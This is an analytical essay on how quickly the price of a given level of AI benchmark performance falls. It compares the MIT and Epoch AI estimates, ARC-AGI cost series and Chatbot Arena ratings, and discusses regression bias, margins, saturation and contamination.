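To isolate the last cause, Gundlach and colleagues start from the frontier rate for open-weight models, because they assume competition keeps the prices of those models close to costs. They then divide by their estimate of the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, this gives an algorithmic improvement of 4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2 times a year, and on AIME it gives 3.3. In log rates, the full decline splits up as follows.

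| Benchmark | All frontier models | Gap between all and open-weight | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| AIME | 2.46 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 1.19 |

The two figures for algorithms agree well, but the gap that the team partly attributes to competition is more than six times as large on AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Competition seems unlikely to affect the price of mathematics so much more than the price of science, since the same companies sell both through the same models. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, or the difference may be noise.

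The figure of 3 also depends on the frontier sample. The same calculation for all open-weight models gives 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean that models needed slightly more computation each year to reach the same score.

The hardware adjustment is less of a concern. Epoch AI, the source of the trend, says leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a factor of 1.3. The MIT team read this as a 30% fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43 (1 / 0.7). Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. Any hardware factor from 1.3 to 1.5 leaves the algorithmic factor between 3.1 and 3.5. A larger uncertainty is that operations per dollar may not capture everything that makes a chip good at running models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed 4.6-fold annual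 growth in capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity.

The assumption about open-weight prices is the weakest step, because the market is much less uniform than it implies. MIRI found Llama 3.1 70B priced from $0.20 to $2.90 per million tokens, with a median of about $0.70, and noted that the cheapest hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers. Many open-weight models have no competing hosts. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 137 with a single host on the marketplace OpenRouter and only 14 with ten or more.

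There is also direct evidence of large margins. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the software group LMSYS, describes running DeepSeek's open-weight model for $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. DeepSeek's own figures, covered in Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, put a day's running costs at $87,072 and theoretical revenue at $562,027. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek gave away much of the service.

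Margins bias the estimate only if they changed between April 2024 and November 2025, since a constant margin would raise every price in proportion and leave the slope unchanged. If the cheapest hosts went from charging twice their costs to charging exactly their costs over those 19 months, that alone would make prices fall by a factor of 1.55 a year, and the algorithmic factor would be 2.1 instead of 3.2. If they started at five times their costs, it would be 1.2. Prices can move that fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the token price of other models to about half their price within two quarters, after DeepSeek released R1.

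The team uses the lowest price for each model, which helps because a host with a high margin rarely has the lowest price. But hosts can cut costs by storing a model's parameters at lower precision, so the cheapest version may not reach the score that Epoch AI measured. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) finds that the same model can differ in answer quality from one host to another. When a reader of the earlier post questioned the link between price and cost, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices with speed in mind and said they knew of no data that would settle the question.

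*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of how quickly AI could accelerate its own development, uses this result, 3.22 times a year with an interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and gives it half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress. The interval reflects the scatter in the regression but doesn't account for changing margins or the choice of the frontier sample.

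### Why the best performance gets more expensive

While the price of a fixed score falls, the cost of getting the best available score has grown 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these rates from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the rates are rough, but the upward trend is clear. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified.

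The two trends are compatible because the cost of a test run is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose the best model of one year solves a set of problems with 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, for $1. A year later, tokens cost $1 per million, so the same result costs $0.10. A new model can solve harder problems that were previously out of reach, but it needs 10 million tokens, which cost $10. The best performance now costs ten times as much because it takes 100 times as many tokens, each at a tenth of the price.

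Buyers' behaviour fits this pattern. Demirer and colleagues report that the token price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or a factor of about 32 per year (a log rate of 3.45). They also report that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat through 2025, as customers kept moving to better models.

So some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more. To measure how much, the MIT team reversed the regression to estimate how fast scores rise with and without cost held fixed. Among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 with cost held fixed. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the faster rate and 66% at the slower one. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is therefore associated with higher spending, compared with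 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified.

This second regression also gives a much higher estimate of the price decline. In the GPQA Diamond fit, a tenfold increase in spending goes with a rise of 0.57 on the logit scale (the published coefficients are consistent with each other only if the team used base-10 logarithms here). A year of progress goes with a rise of 0.68, the same as multiplying spending by 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16. The price of a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of about 16 a year (a log rate of 2.75), compared with 5.3 in the first estimate, which used the same 53 data points. For AIME the factor is about 29 instead of 11.7.

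The disagreement comes from how each regression treats scatter. A fit of price on score treats the scores as exact, so any noise in them makes high scores look less expensive than they are. Since later models score higher, the fit understates how much cheaper they have become. A fit of score on price has the opposite bias. Both quantities are surely noisy, so the true rate is probably between the two. Both of the higher figures lie outside the study's 90% intervals, so the choice of which variable to predict matters more than the sampling error.

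### Comparison with other estimates

The MIT team regards its results as close to those of Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 and 3.2 a year on AIME 2024. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because their cost of pass includes a human expert's fee for every problem that no model can solve, which is $20 for an AIME problem. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the only model available, the average AIME problem costs $2.03, though one attempt by o3-mini costs about $0.02. Nearly all of the $2.03 is the human's fee for the few problems that o3-mini never solves.

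The AIME rate therefore mostly reflects how quickly models learned to solve more of the problems. Cheaper solutions to problems they could already solve contributed little. Most of the improvement came from reasoning models. Erol and colleagues' figures imply that without them, the final cost would have been about five times as high on AIME and four times as high on MATH-500.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's from 2025: they count all the tokens in a run, their data start a year later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The larger number of models is a convincing reason, given how far a single model could move Epoch AI's four-point lines. Counting tokens matters because the MIT data include reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out.

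The later start is a less convincing explanation. The MIT team suggests that it may have missed unusually large price changes in the technology's first years by starting later. But Epoch AI's median rate rose when it dropped the data from before 2024, so a later start should have raised the MIT estimates. How the two studies handle score levels probably explains more of the difference. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each level, including recent ones where prices were falling fastest, whereas the MIT team's headline rates average over easy and hard scores. The rate for the MIT team's top band, 31 times a year, is well within Epoch AI's range.

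## Epoch AI's 2026 estimate: 13 times a year, and slower as a level ages

In September 2026, eighteen months after its first estimate, Epoch AI published a second one based on the cost of answering a test question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, co-written with Luke Emberson) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year (a log rate of 2.56). That rate is an average over levels of different ages. Roodman and Bye, in an article summarising the report, write that the price falls by a factor of 75 a year when a level is new and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

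### Cost per question instead of price per token

Epoch AI's 2025 study compared prices per token, so it had to leave out reasoning models. The 2026 study can include them because it uses the average cost of answering a question, which covers thinking tokens. For each date, the researchers look for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. A reasoning model can think briefly or at length, so the cheapest way depends on the reasoning setting and token budget as well as the model. Counting every token also avoids the price reversals that Chen and colleagues documented.

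The 2026 estimate still has one weakness of the 2025 method. A single model that does better on exams than on other tasks, as Phi-4 does, can set the price. Trying each model at several settings also adds candidates, which raises the chance that one passes by luck.

Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games (log rates of 1.95 to 2.30) and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics (2.77 to 2.94). A plausible reason is that developers train models heavily on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and have little commercial reason to do the same for chess puzzles. If so, part of the mathematics rate comes from training on that kind of problem.

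Costs also fall less smoothly than a quarterly rate suggests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

### A 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond

In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, did equally well for $0.0004 a question. They estimate that the price fell 725-fold. Both the o3 and Luna results need a closer look.

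Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, which is when OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini. Epoch AI's own capability data list o3 under 16 April. The cost suggests that the name is right and the date is wrong, since Erol and colleagues put the cost of one o3-mini attempt at a competition mathematics problem at about $0.02. The threshold also suggests this, since TechSpot gives it as 81.25%, the expected score for a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest (0.75 + 0.25/4). The "75%" is therefore probably corrected for guessing, and o3, the stronger model, is more likely to have reached it.

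The end price of $0.0004 per answer almost certainly reflects a price cut. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Luna went on sale on 9 July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists these prices alongside the reduced ones of $0.20 and $1.20, which OpenAI introduced on 30 July. At the launch price, $0.0004 would buy at most 67 output tokens, even if reading the question were free. At the reduced price, it buys up to 333. The same answers would have cost $0.002 each at the launch price, and the fall would have been 145-fold.

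These are the annual factors for each combination of dates, with log rates in brackets.

| Start date | Luna at its launch price (9 July 2026) | Luna after the cut (30 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 32 (3.47) | 83 (4.41) |
| 16 April 2025 | 57 (4.05) | 167 (5.12) |

An eleven-week date error and a single price cut can together change the annual factor fivefold. All four factors are well above the study's average of 13, so the example is not typical. The cut also lowered the cost of every level that Luna can reach, on any benchmark, so the five benchmarks are not five independent measurements.

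Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees such declines as a reason to think open models threaten the leading developers less than people suppose. For proliferation, it matters that Luna is a closed model, so OpenAI's safeguards still apply to anyone who buys this score for $0.0004 a question.

### Why the age of a level matters

The price of a new capability level falls by 66% a quarter, and the price of a two-year-old level falls by 32%. In log terms, the annual rate of decline drops from 4.32 to 1.55, or 36% of the initial rate, which is a larger slowdown than the halving Roodman and Bye describe. A tenfold fall takes a little over six months at the first rate and about 18 months at the second.

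The average rate of 13-fold a year is wrong for both new and old levels. Suppose two tasks each cost $100 today, one at a level that models have just reached and one at a level they reached two years ago. At the average rate, both would cost $7.70 in a year. If the log rate declines in a straight line between the two published values, the new level's price falls 38-fold in its first year, to about $2.70, while the old level's price falls to about $21. On the same assumption, the price falls at a rate of 13-fold a year only when the level is about 15 months old.

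The average also depends on how old the sampled levels are. If half are new and half are two years old, the mean log rate is 2.93, or 19 times a year. If three quarters are two years old, it is 2.24, or 9.4 times a year, even though every level follows the same path as before. Two studies can disagree by a factor of two because one sampled newer levels.

A level's age may explain why prices fell fastest in the MIT team's top band of GPQA scores, which models had reached last. It may also explain part of the speed-up in Epoch AI's 2025 study, since the trends that began after January 2024 were mostly for newly reached levels. But it can't explain the whole speed-up, because prices also fell faster after that date for levels that models had reached earlier.

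Not every level follows the pattern, either. Luna's price cut made the price of a level at least 15 months old fall by a factor of five in one day, more than a two-year-old level's price typically falls in a year. The FrontierMath costs that stayed flat and then dropped also went against it.

Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of capability, until competition and better technology drive the price down. *The Price of Intelligence* finds that the prices of individual models fell by only 0.10 log points a year (a factor of 1.1) over 2025 and 2026. Any premium must therefore disappear mostly because cheaper models arrive, rather than because companies cut the prices of existing ones.

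The same pattern could also arise without a premium. The first model to reach a level is often near the limit of its ability, where each extra point takes many more tokens. Suppose that model scores 60 for $1 but needs $10 to score 70. A slightly better model might score 70 for $2, cutting the price of that level fivefold, while the price of scoring 60, which was already easy, falls much less. This would happen even with only one company selling AI models, whereas competition can remove a premium only once a rival catches up.

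### Subsidies, discounts and the cost of checking

A list price may be lower than the cost of producing the answer. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how they account for AI companies' losses and expected a much flatter curve if they included those losses.

The effect is probably smaller than that. As with profit margins, only a change in the subsidy affects the rate of decline. Suppose developers charged their full costs in 2023 and only half of them in 2026. The growing subsidy would add ln 2 / 3, or 0.23, to the yearly log rate of price decline, and costs would have fallen by a factor of about 10 a year, compared with 13 for prices. Even if prices had fallen to a tenth of costs by 2026, costs would still have fallen by a factor of about 6 a year. Company losses also include the cost of training future models, which is not part of the cost of answering a question today.

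Subsidies and thin margins matter more for a single price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes Luna's 80% price cut to greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices. OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its middle model, by only 20% and did not change the price of Sol, its strongest. Luna may have gained most from the new efficiency, but the cuts also look like a response to competition at the cheap end of the market.

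Discounts have the opposite effect. OpenAI charges 90% less for input it has stored from an earlier request, but 25% more than the ordinary rate to store it. Suppose an AI agent rereads the same 100,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. At Luna's launch price, that input would cost $5.00 without the discount and about $0.62 with it. The discount makes little difference to short exam questions, so a price series based on them can miss a large saving on long tasks.

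Checking adds a cost that hardly falls. Another reader, Mira, argued that the price of finished work also includes retries and paying the person who approves the result, and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13 times a year. If an expert's check costs $1, the price of a checked answer in the GPQA example fell only 23%, from $1.30 to just over $1.00.

Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but warn against reading them as exact.

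### Leaked questions and missing kinds of work

Roodman and Bye do not discuss contamination. It could matter, because people were already discussing GPQA Diamond's questions and training models before most of the cheap models in the study existed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test among its legacy evaluations. As a rough guide to the size of the problem, *The Price of Intelligence* finds that excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination changes its price index by 0.49 log points a year. An error of that size in either direction would put Epoch AI's estimate between 8 and 21 times a year.

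The choice of subjects may matter as much. The estimate covers mathematics, science and games but not programming or factual recall, although Epoch AI runs tests of both, including SWE-bench Verified and SimpleQA Verified. Cheap models can do well on exams but poorly on factual recall, as Phi-4 did, so the price of factual recall has probably fallen more slowly than the price of exam performance.

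### DNA sequencing, batteries and electricity

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These multiples compare log rates. For AI, a 13-fold price drop each year is a log rate of ln 13, or 2.56. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a log rate of ln 100 / 33, or 0.14 a year. AI's rate is about 18 times that. The table applies the same conversion to the other technologies, using the periods that Stewart (2026) gives in *The Epoch Brief*.

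| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied log rate | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2021–2026 | – | 2.56 | 13 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The AI series covers five years, but its direct measurements begin only in 2023, and the evidence before that is rougher. The other series cover two to eight decades, so they average their fastest years with much slower ones.

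A deeper problem is that a benchmark score is not a consistent unit of output. A kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1973 as in 1892, but two models with the same exam score may differ in almost everything else. Roodman and Bye compare AI's progress to a new car whose price drops from $50,000 to $296 in two years. A buyer would expect the $296 car to do everything the $50,000 one did, but the benchmark evidence shows only that the cheaper AI model matches the older one on a few tests.

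The slowdown with age also makes the comparison unequal. The electricity series follows one unit for 81 years, while the AI average keeps adding new levels, whose prices fall fastest, and this raises the average. A fairer comparison would follow a single AI level as it ages. At two years old, its log rate of 1.55 is still 2.4 times the average for DNA sequencing, so AI prices still fall faster, though by a smaller margin. The quality-adjusted index in *The Price of Intelligence* fell at 0.73 log points a year, or by a factor of about 2.1, hardly faster than DNA sequencing's 1.9.

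## ARC-AGI: a price that collapses as the test is outgrown

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very little data. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, so factual knowledge should not help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The paper comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the test.

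The foundation publishes the cost per task beside each score because, with enough spending, a system can try rule after rule until one fits the examples. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by this kind of brute force. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a high score counts for less if it was expensive to achieve.

### From thousands of dollars to two cents

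In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Neither run has a firm price. The blogger Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper mode cost $6,677 on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The foundation gave no cost for the larger run, but that run would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle if cost rose in proportion to computation.

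Those figures later went up. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, lists $200 a task for the 75% score and more than $1,000 for the 88% score. OpenAI never sold the preview, so any estimate of its token prices has to use another model's rates. A footnote to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions an estimate based on the prices of o1-pro, an earlier and very expensive OpenAI model, which may explain the increase. Multiplying $200 by 172 would put the larger run at about $34,000 a task, though another later estimate is $4,500.

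The later prices are much more certain. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 a task, and within weeks GPT-5.2 had brought the price of the higher level down to about $12. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model dated 31 July 2026, scored 89.0% for $0.02 a task at its highest reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. These are the annual factors from the o3 preview to DeepSeek, with log rates in brackets.

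| Level on ARC-AGI-1 | Starting cost per task | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 75.7% | $17 (first figure) | 65 (4.18) |
| 75.7% | $200 (later estimate) | 305 (5.72) |
| 87.5% | $2,900 (172 × $17) | 1,600 (7.38) |
| 87.5% | $34,000 (172 × $200) | 7,500 (8.92) |

The last two rates are faster than any in Epoch AI's 2025 study, but they start from a product nobody could buy. Much of the fall also came from dropping the preview's many parallel attempts at each puzzle. A better series starts with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a list price. Between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, the price fell 25-fold in eight and a half months, equivalent to about 99-fold a year (a log rate of 4.59). Because the foundation rounds costs to the nearest cent, the true annual factor could be between about 70 and 150. It could be higher still, because DeepSeek also scored 84% at its lowest setting, presumably for less than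 two cents.

The leaderboard's rules can bias a series in the opposite direction. According to its notes, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that the larger o3 run exceeded. If the first system to reach a capability level is excluded for this reason, a price series built from the leaderboard would start too low and fall too slowly.

### The same models on a harder version

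ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles still use grids but chain several rules together, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The table shows how five models did on both versions. The figures come from ARC Prize, the forum comment and The Decoder, a news site.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9%, $2.52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.3%, $0.12 | 4.4%, $0.20 |
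| Grok 4 | about 68%, about $1 | about 16%, $2 to $4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75%, $0.49 | 31%, $0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, highest setting | 89.0%, $0.02 | 61.4%, $0.04 |

Attempting a puzzle costs only about two to four times as much on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, but the price of a given score differs far more. In 2025, GPT-5 mini scored 54% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.12 a task. The best verified system on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 also scored 54%, but for about $30 a task (ARC Prize, 2025), which is about 250 times as much. The company Poetiq built that system by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly.

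DeepSeek then passed that score for $0.04, a 750-fold fall in about eight months, or more than 20,000-fold per year (a log rate of about 10). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% for $2.20, and the price of that score fell at least 55-fold over the same months. As with the o3 preview, the steepest rate starts from a system that set its record by paying for repeated attempts.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of a game

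ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The score for each level is a typical human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. At launch the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

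Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 and 99.9% for $18,817 in two different setups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The higher score came from a provider adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 in July, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

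The unpublished set has 55 games, so Astra's 99.9% score cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. With the standard harness, turning reasoning off nearly doubled Astra's cost, from $26,098 at full effort to $49,791, and lowered its score from 62.7% to 35.2%. Presumably, with reasoning on, it needed fewer moves once it had worked out a game.

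ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%. The winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%.

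So the price of "60% on ARC" at the end of July 2026 was at most two cents a task on ARC-AGI-1 and four cents on ARC-AGI-2. The same score on ARC-AGI-3 had no known price until September, when it cost hundreds of dollars a game.

### What goes wrong near the ceiling

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, The Decoder described both earlier versions as effectively saturated. Saturation gradually makes a price series less reliable, starting before any model scores 100%.

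The practical ceiling is usually a little below a perfect score. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, although between them they solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. Some benchmarks also contain faulty items, such as a puzzle with two defensible rules but only one accepted answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 puzzles in 100 are faulty and every model fails them. Those puzzles account for 3 of the 40 errors made by a model that scores 60%, 3 of the 11 errors at 89%, and all the errors at 97%. A score above 97% would show only that the model had guessed which rule the puzzle's author intended.

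Differences between scores shrink too. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84%, 87% and 89% on ARC-AGI-1 at its three reasoning settings, and 46%, 56% and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2. With 100 puzzles, a score near 89% has a standard error of about 3 points. The ARC-AGI-1 scores therefore hardly distinguish the settings, while the ARC-AGI-2 scores clearly separate the lowest from the highest.

A threshold near the maximum score sorts models badly. If the threshold is 95% on 100 puzzles, a model that solves 93% of such puzzles in the long run will pass about 29% of the time, and a better model that solves 96% will fail about 21% of the time. Results can fall very close to a threshold. At its highest setting, DeepSeek beats the preview's 87.5%, but at the next setting down it misses by half a puzzle.

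Engineering fixes can also raise a score. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at medium effort, it received answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the leaderboard counts missing answers as wrong. Seven missing answers make little difference to a score of 53%, but they would be more than half the errors at 89%. A developer could cross a high threshold by fixing time-outs and output formats, without making the model better at finding rules. In late 2025, ARC Prize judged that engineering was the main obstacle to a top score on the first two versions of the test.

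### Joining an old test to a new one

Replacing a saturated test makes differences between models measurable again, but prices on the new test are not comparable with those on the old one. If an analyst tracking the price of a 54% score had switched from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, the series would have jumped from $0.12 or less to $30, though no model had become more expensive. The steep fall that followed would have looked like a sudden acceleration in the price decline.

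When statisticians replace a product in a price index, they price the old and new products side by side for a while. For a benchmark, that means running the same models at the same settings on both tests and finding which scores correspond. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31% on ARC-AGI-2, so those two scores can be treated as the same level of capability. The price of that level fell from $0.49 to at most $0.02 on ARC-AGI-1 and from $0.81 to at most $0.04 on ARC-AGI-2. The price fell by annual factors of about 99 and 74 (log rates of 4.59 and 4.31), which agree closely given the rounding. The two versions give very different rates only when the analyst holds the same percentage fixed on both.

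A sound link between the two tests needs several models whose scores are well away from both the floor and the ceiling. The released o3 is little use because its 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 reflects only a handful of solved puzzles. The two tests must also measure much the same ability, so that models rank similarly on both. The five models in the table above rank in the same order on both tests.

ARC-AGI-3 is much harder to link to the earlier grid puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored at the floor in May and Astra, with the adapter, scored at the ceiling in September, so few models can have had scores in the useful range. The games also require exploration, which the puzzles did not, and their score measures efficiency as well as success. Even a link within ARC-AGI-3 would have to hold the harness fixed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, so an analyst who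 switched from one to the other would record progress even though the model had not changed.

### Had the models learned the format?

The foundation keeps its scoring puzzles private, which guards against leaked answers, but it believes that developers' models have learned the format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Deep Think's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as in ARC's colour code.

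*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could go further than recognising the format. A developer has a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the cycle. After millions of puzzles, a private one is likely to resemble something the model has practised. The foundation can't tell whether developers did this on purpose, or how much it raised scores. The colour code proves that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising for a famous public dataset, but it gives little indication of how much the model benefited. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on the public puzzles, so even the first price in the series came from a model that had practised on ARC material.

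The case for real progress is also strong. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without a reasoning stage still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, although their training data was just as likely to include material about it, so exposure alone is not enough to score well. The foundation accepts that reasoning models can adapt to puzzles further from their training data than older models could, and The Decoder credits the high scores to genuine breakthroughs. Anyone who needs to solve puzzles of this kind can now do so for two cents, however the model learned to solve them.

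But a family of puzzles can be very narrow. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model only on ARC puzzles and scored 44% on the public set for a total of 67 cents. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a hand-designed program that costs $0.000035 a task. If a price study included such systems, they would set the price at low scores, though neither can write an email. A harness for the games can be narrow too. With one that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

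The foundation designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of adaptation to new tasks than any score on the grid puzzles. Each game cost Astra about $340, roughly 17,000 times the two cents DeepSeek spent per puzzle.

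## Chatbot Arena: cheap models tuned to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. Unlike exams and puzzles, it has no fixed questions to memorise and no maximum score. But a developer can tune a cheap model to please voters without making it more capable, or test many versions and publish the one voters like best.

### From votes to ratings

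A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best explains who beat whom. On the scale the site uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

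P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

The models at the top of the leaderboard have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points. A small error in a rating can therefore move a model several places.

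### GPT-4's level at two prices

In October 2024, Google's very small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B passed the original GPT-4 on the Arena. These two models are the relevant entries in Epoch AI's 2025 price table.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens | Arena rating | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 1,186 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $2.19 | 1,260 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | 1,211 | 75 |
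| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 1,358 | 88 |

The cheapest model at GPT-4's level cost $0.07 in October 2024 if the level is measured by Arena rating, and $2.19, about 31 times as much, if it is measured by MMLU score. The prices differ because Flash-8B, the $0.07 model, reached GPT-4's Arena rating but got 25% of the MMLU questions wrong, compared with 14% for GPT-4. A line fitted to the Arena prices falls by a factor of about 76 a year (a log rate of 4.32), compared with a factor of 16 a year (2.75) for MMLU.

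Both measurements can be right. Suppose that on 80% of prompts the two models' answers are equally correct and voters choose by style, preferring Flash-8B 60% of the time. On the other 20%, GPT-4 wins 70% of the votes because of its greater knowledge. Flash-8B then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54% of votes overall, which is what a 25-point lead implies. A user with ordinary questions could switch to Flash-8B and be happier, while a user who depends on the harder 20% would be worse off. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise factual errors.

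The gap between the two prices closed in February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash met both thresholds for $0.18. But Gemini 1.5 Flash had already passed GPT-4's Arena rating for $0.13 in May 2024, so GPT-4's level first cost less than $0.20 about nine months earlier by Arena rating than by exam score. Phi-4 shows the opposite pattern, looking stronger on exams than in the Arena.

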